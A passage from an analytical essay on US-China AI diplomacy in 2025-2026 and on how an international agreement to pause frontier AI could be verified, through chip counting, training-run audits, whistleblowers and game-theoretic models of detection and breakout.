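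In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. China presents it as a way to share AI with developing countries and coordinate rules. At the Shanghai conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). Poorer countries have good reasons to welcome these efforts, since American companies offer many of them little. The efforts also help Chinese companies find customers and give Beijing a larger say over standards. Such an organisation could not slow frontier research unless the United States joined, and the present administration is very unlikely to.

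### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The Biden administration held one round of official AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi took up the subject again in Beijing in May 2026, but Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) points out that they signed nothing on it. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the promise of the new channels as uncertain, while Fudan University (2026) considers the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

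Each side has attributed the talks to the other's weakness. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He expected to write American best practices and values into the result and "roll those out to the world". Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the advantage, Asia Times reports. Both accounts are for domestic audiences, but they suggest that neither government wants to appear to need an agreement, which makes it harder for either to make the first concession.

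Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced the first joint commitments on AI of Trump's second term. The two governments published separate accounts. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Tulsa Today reprinted as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) summarises the Chinese release.

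| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

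The texts agree closely on substance, even though the two governments often describe their meetings very differently. The seemingly trivial disagreement over the name could cause trouble later. An American official who reports an "SI incident" might mean any failure of an AI system, but no incident involving superintelligence in the technical sense has ever happened. Stan (2026) writes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet doesn't define an incident. Before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that amount to national security threats. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what either side would have to tell the other.

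Trump quickly limited what the agreement meant. He said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. According to Stan, Kratsios wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, but quoted analysts who said the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The two armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel if an AI system caused a military scare.

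Bessent described the dialogue most fully in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology, and to set up a direct line for serious incidents. He also said that "we should harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His list covers the two easiest kinds of agreement and touches on the third, but he said nothing about limits on training.

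### Shenzhen, "minimum guardrails" and Miami

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times. The same day, in a speech to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting, Trump said AI was almost entirely good but needed care. He added that the United States opposed and would not allow any "globalist" regulation that would control or stifle it, Veja reports.

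The two positions differ more in tone than in content. Xi did not ask for a limit on training, and a country in second place gives up very little by making a general call for coordination. Trump objects to rules from international bodies, but has accepted talks and an alert channel with China. Both can therefore support the dialogue without slowing their laboratories. A real test of their willingness to accept limits would be a Chinese offer to restrict something Chinese companies want to do, or an American offer that did not depend on the United States staying ahead.

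The reported "minimum guardrails" for AI safety should not be counted as an agreement for now. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) said the leaders had agreed at the meeting to establish them, but the official accounts do not support this. Xinhua reported a proposal by Xi and no agreed guardrails. Bessent, speaking the next day, described only the understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Trump had talked of "joint guardrails", so the report may exaggerate his remark.

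It is also unclear how much of a dialogue took place in November. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the promised "next exchange" probably referred to the leaders' own meeting. If so, they had an hour to cover AI, trade, Taiwan and Iran. The two sides had not yet settled the details of the incident channel that day, but Veja expected them to do so shortly afterwards. Work on trade was moving faster. The new Board of Trade had already met by video on 13 November, and its working group on farm goods was due to meet soon, according to Ng.

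The leaders' next chance is the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December at Trump's Doral resort in Miami. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump told Fox News Xi would come. On 4 December he said only that China would be represented in some way. The summit is unlikely to produce rules for AI. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern the technology, and *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that the United States had stripped down the agenda. The programme described in WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026) includes AI as a topic at a university forum three days before the summit.

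AI may come up in Miami as a trade dispute instead. China wants the United States to ease its restrictions on chips and AI, according to Standart's *Преди срещата на Г-20! Кой отива при Тръмп*, and the trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January. Chips are probably the most valuable thing Washington could offer in return for Chinese limits on training. But selling them would shrink the compute lead that makes it fairly safe for the United States to slow down. Trading chips for limits would make sense only if the limits were easy to check and the chips arrived gradually.

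### Britain and the other middle powers

Britain's greatest success as a host was the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. Rishi Sunak invited China over the objections of some in his own party, and got American and Chinese officials to sign the same declaration. Agreement was easier then because the declaration committed its signatories to nothing and the Biden administration wanted international talks on AI safety. Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027 and could put AI back on the group's agenda, but Trump would still have to agree to anything that came of it.

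Testing is a more durable contribution. Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to an international network of government testing bodies that runs joint exercises to make results comparable. Members include the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. If the United States and China exchange testing methods, as Bessent expects, British staff could help to show whether the two countries' tests measure the same thing. But China might not accept them as neutral, because the institute works closely with its American counterpart and has tested Chinese models alongside it. Singapore may be better placed, since in 2025 it brought together researchers from American and Chinese institutions to agree on priorities for safety research.

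Smaller powers have sometimes drafted agreements that larger ones later signed. Britain, for example, proposed the Biological Weapons Convention. But by the time governments signed it in 1972, the United States had already given up biological weapons for its own reasons, and the Soviet Union intended to keep them. A good draft can save time once the main powers want an agreement, but I see little evidence that it makes them want one.

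Some middle powers can also apply economic pressure. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory used with those chips. If the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supplied only countries that accepted certain limits, both the United States and China would have to take those limits seriously. The Dutch and Japanese governments have already restricted sales to China, at American urging. Restricting sales to the United States would mean defying the country that protects them, and an American government could respond with tariffs or by withholding its own technology. The three countries would be more likely to use restrictions to hold both sides to an agreement that the United States had already accepted.

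## How an agreement to slow AI could be checked

Suppliers of chip-making machines could punish a country for breaking an AI agreement only if someone noticed the breach in time. *Verification* is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. The 1972 ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union broke in secret, had no means of verification. Parties to an AI agreement would mainly look for a *breakout*, a secret or sudden return to restricted work.

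### Why inspectors would start with chips

Progress in AI comes from data, algorithms and compute. A spy can carry data and algorithms on a disk, but a frontier training run needs a large building full of scarce chips. It may take 10,000 to 100,000 of them, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). A handful of factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Satellite images and power supply records can help inspectors find these sites.

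Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, sometimes only a few chips. The best open-weight models take up about a terabyte, and nobody has found a way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. Barnett therefore thinks that governments should stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it. This is a problem for people who want to race now and use the lead for a pause later, because once such a model exists, inspectors may have to watch every small cluster that could run it.

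### Declaring, counting and inspecting

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider rules on any work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm four things:

1. The developer really did the work it declared.
2. That work kept to the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large job.
4. No large data centre is missing from the declarations.

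A state that wanted to cheat would choose the breach that was hardest to detect. If inspectors had a 90% chance of noticing each of three other kinds of breach but a 20% chance of noticing a hidden data centre, the state would build the data centre and have only about a 20% chance of being caught.

| Step | What happens | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Owners report large clusters, and users report what they ran on them | A list of sites needs no new technology |
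| Counting | Inspectors visit sites, count chips and install cameras | Could start now, given access |
| Tracking | Factories report new chips, and chips report their own location | Factory records are feasible now; location reports need new chips |
| Confirming a training run | Inspectors repeat parts of it and account for the site's total computing | Needs development |
| Testing a model | An agreed program tests the model without revealing it | Small trials so far |
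| Learning from people | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work | Exists now |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the visits and cameras are mainly for making sure that declared chips stay where they are. The main obstacle is political, since governments would have to let foreign inspectors in. A list of sites is less sensitive than the models inside them, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Chips sold before the agreement would be harder to find than new ones, especially if smugglers had moved them without formal records.

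### Confirming what a training run was

A camera can show that 50,000 chips have stayed in a building but not what they computed. To let inspectors check that, the developer would have to declare its code, its training data and its finished model, along with copies of the model saved during training. Baker and colleagues outline one way to test such a declaration:

1. The developer loads the material onto a small computer cluster that both sides guard.
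2. The cluster repeats some stretches of the training and compares the results with the saved copies.
3. Sensors in the data centre, such as power meters, provide an estimate of how much computing the site did in total.
4. Inspectors add up the declared work and look for a shortfall.

The estimate in the third step has a margin of error. If it were 3%, a site with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 3,000, about the scale the rules are meant to cover. A developer might also prepare code or data that makes the repeated stretches look right, and researchers still need to develop tests for this.

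Other methods would record the data that chips exchange, or use security features inside the chips to log their work. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced chips with some of these features, but Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could defeat the current versions. China and the United States would also each have to trust the features in chips designed by the other.

Similar features could protect a developer's secrets during a test. Both sides would supply encrypted data to an agreed program, which would run the test and reveal only a pass or a fail. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic. Determined cheats could probably get around all these technical methods, so an agreement signed today would have to rely mostly on counting chips and on people.

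### Whistleblowers

A secret project needs staff, and any of them might expose it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests offering whistleblowers secure reporting channels, rewards, and asylum for themselves and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already offers whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

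The chance that someone will expose a secret project depends on how many people know about it and how loyal or frightened they are. If each person has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20. A large staff does not guarantee exposure, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. A Chinese whistleblower also could not count on the courts for protection.

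### Why limits on research are harder to check

Scher and Barnett work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. Both start from a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that could postpone superintelligence for decades. Scher argues that a lasting halt would have to restrict research as well as training, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with fewer chips.

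Research needs much less equipment. An earlier study by Barnett, which Scher cites, found that about half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 took less computing power to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Inspectors could not find every cluster of that size, whereas the rules that Baker and colleagues consider apply only to thousands of chips.

A limit on research is also harder to define than a limit on training. Inspectors can compare the number of operations in a training run with an agreed maximum, but to enforce a limit on research they would have to judge whether an experiment was likely to make frontier AI more capable. Even the researcher may not know this in advance.

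Still, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want a big cluster. Inspectors could review the training on monitored clusters for undeclared methods. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Interviews would help much less once AI systems could do the research, because a secret project would then need chips but few people.

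Scher lists 28 possible measures and considers whistleblowers and intelligence work the most useful against secret projects. For known laboratories, Scher prefers automated review of their code and of what their models are doing. The list also includes monitoring software on researchers' devices and official review of papers before publication. Scher acknowledges that governments could use these two measures to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. A democracy might reasonably refuse them even if it accepted inspectors in its data centres.

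### How certain detection has to be

Inspection doesn't have to catch every cheat to make cheating a bad bet. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that have agreed to pause frontier AI. Each country's payoff depends on what both do:

- 3.2 if it breaks out and the other does not respond in time;
- 2.5 if both keep the agreement;
- 1.0 if both race;
- 0.6 if it waits while the other breaks out.

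If one country detects a breakout in time, it resumes its own work and both get 1.0. A country that cheats can therefore expect 1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of timely detection. At *p* = 0.32 this is about 2.5, the value of keeping the agreement, so in this example roughly a one-in-three chance of timely detection is enough to remove the gain from cheating.

The required probability rises with the value of a successful breakout. If that value were 10 instead of 3.2, *p* would have to be 83%. People who believe the winner's advantage is very large (premise 4) therefore need much better inspection before relying on an agreement.

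Gan measures the intensity of monitoring by *m*, the average number of findings a month if a country is cheating. The chance of detection within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). If the other country has 12 months in which to respond, a 32% chance of detection in that time requires *m* = 0.032. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*, or about 0.86 in this case. This leaves 1.64 from the agreement, which is still more than the 1.0 from a race.

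In the example, the countries can monitor each other enough to make a breakout unprofitable and still gain from cooperating, but a country that broke out anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government that feared a reckless or badly informed rival would want that chance to be lower. Reducing it to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which would cost each country 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating.

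### Why the time to respond gets shorter

The time available for a response depends on how quickly a cheat could catch up. In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research at speed *a* and also closes a fraction *δ* of the gap *G* each month by learning from the leader. If these rates stayed constant and the leader stopped, the follower would catch up after ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ* months. The gap closes more slowly as it narrows, because the follower has less to learn from the leader. Gan adjusts the model so that a follower starting six months behind takes 12 months to catch up, using both numbers from the AI Futures Project.

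A pause on models does not stop companies from adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months during the pause and that this doubles research capacity every year. The later a country starts cheating, therefore, the more chips it has and the less time it needs to match the most advanced models from before the pause, even though the visible gap between the two countries' models has not changed.

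| Months into the pause | Time for the follower to catch up | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, enough monitoring costs as much as the countries gain from cooperating. After that, both would rather race than pay for it. Cheaper monitoring postpones this date, and a slower response brings it forward. The next table gives the last month in which the agreement can hold, for different monitoring costs and delays between a finding and the leader's restart.

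| Cost of monitoring | No delay | One-month delay | Two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| As in the example | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double | Never | Never | Never |

The countries can also agree to do equal amounts of safety research and let inspectors check it. This makes cooperation more valuable and extends the agreement to month 25.5. If compute doubled every three months, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. A limit on making new chips would presumably make the agreement last longer, and it would be one of the easier limits to check because few factories make the chips.

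More evenly matched rivals have less time to respond. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months. At the example's monitoring cost, an agreement between two such countries could not hold even at the start, but it could at half that cost.

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the 18.9-month figure is not a forecast. The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. But in Gan's simulation, a follower that cheated throughout a three-year pause would overtake the paused leader, and the leader would restart and still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If being first to build such AI is what matters, the follower gains much less from a breakout.

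An agreement can also fail if racing is so dangerous that the threat to restart isn't credible. Under the AI Futures Project's risk estimates, which Gan uses, a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader that believed this would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout by racing, and its rival would know it. After about six months of safety research, a race would be safe enough to make the threat credible. With these estimates, the agreement could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

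### Plan A

The most detailed design for such an agreement is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A. It is presented as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the plan in July and named Thomas Larsen and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo among the plan's six authors.

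The plan has three main dates, as Gan summarises it:

- In 2029, the United States and China agree to avoid a race to superintelligence.
- In 2035, they pause frontier development at the level of top human experts.
- In 2040, they restart it.

During the pause, each country declares its compute. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, developers may train models only in audited clusters, and research becomes open to scrutiny. The pause has no fixed end date. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, it can continue indefinitely if researchers still do not know how to make AI reliably pursue the goals people give it.

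The plan also gives each side leverage over the other. According to *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay otherwise critical of the plan, each country's newest computers stand on territory the other can reach, so a country that broke the agreement would risk losing them. This is a more orderly version of the threat to sabotage a rival's project, and it might work faster than restarting research, the only response to a violation in Gan's model.

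A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. It would need cheaper monitoring, faster responses or slower growth in compute to last. Plan A's openness would make secret work harder to hide, but it might also help the follower learn the leader's methods before the pause. The gap between the two countries would then be smaller, leaving them less time to respond to a breakout.

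A more serious weakness is that Plan A would pause AI at the level of top human experts. AI that capable could do AI research, so a hidden cluster too small to train such a system might still run one and use it to invent better methods. By Barnett's reasoning, governments should stop before building anything of that kind. Plan A would have to argue that these systems are worth the danger because they can help with safety research during the pause.

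Inspectors would also have to decide what ambiguous evidence means. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out that someone must judge whether missing compute is an accounting error or a sign of a secret project. The review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no actual procedures for making decisions. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting an explanation, then inspecting more closely, then temporarily shutting down the data centre, and finally imposing partial penalties. Each step takes time, and in Gan's example the first month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. Negotiators would therefore need to set a deadline for each step before any dispute arose.

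### New algorithms, exposed secrets and hidden sites

Algorithmic progress is the strongest objection to relying on chips. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, it would take fewer than 1,000 in a little over four years at the slower rate, or in under 14 months at the faster rate.

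Limits on research would slow this trend. Scher guesses that banning frontier research would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. The halt would then depend on the limits that are hardest to check. Baker and colleagues think verification could give governments time to understand new AI systems and prepare defences before those systems spread, though they do not expect it to hold back a given capability forever.

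Inspectors could also steal secrets or help someone else steal them. Sealed tests and guarded clusters are meant to reduce this risk, but most of that technology isn't ready. Gan's monitoring cost includes only resources, not the harm from leaks. At the start of the example's pause, each country is 0.64 better off than in a race, so it would refuse inspections if it expected the harm from leaks to exceed that.

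Military sites are the hardest places to inspect. A government might have AI chips there for permitted work and still refuse to admit foreign inspectors, and its rival could not tell this from cheating. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. Plan A considers the case of a secret Chinese project beneath a hydroelectric dam and concludes that the project would probably fail. However, *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about secret projects, on which several contributors had different intuitions.

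Countries outside the agreement could sell computing power to a party that was cheating or let its researchers move there. Barnett thinks the parties could manage a few such countries through diplomatic and economic pressure or the threat of force. But the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing quickly. Barnett suggests selling small customers access to distant data centres instead of chips, because this would keep the hardware in places that inspectors could visit. Governments could start doing this before they agreed on any pause, without slowing their own research.
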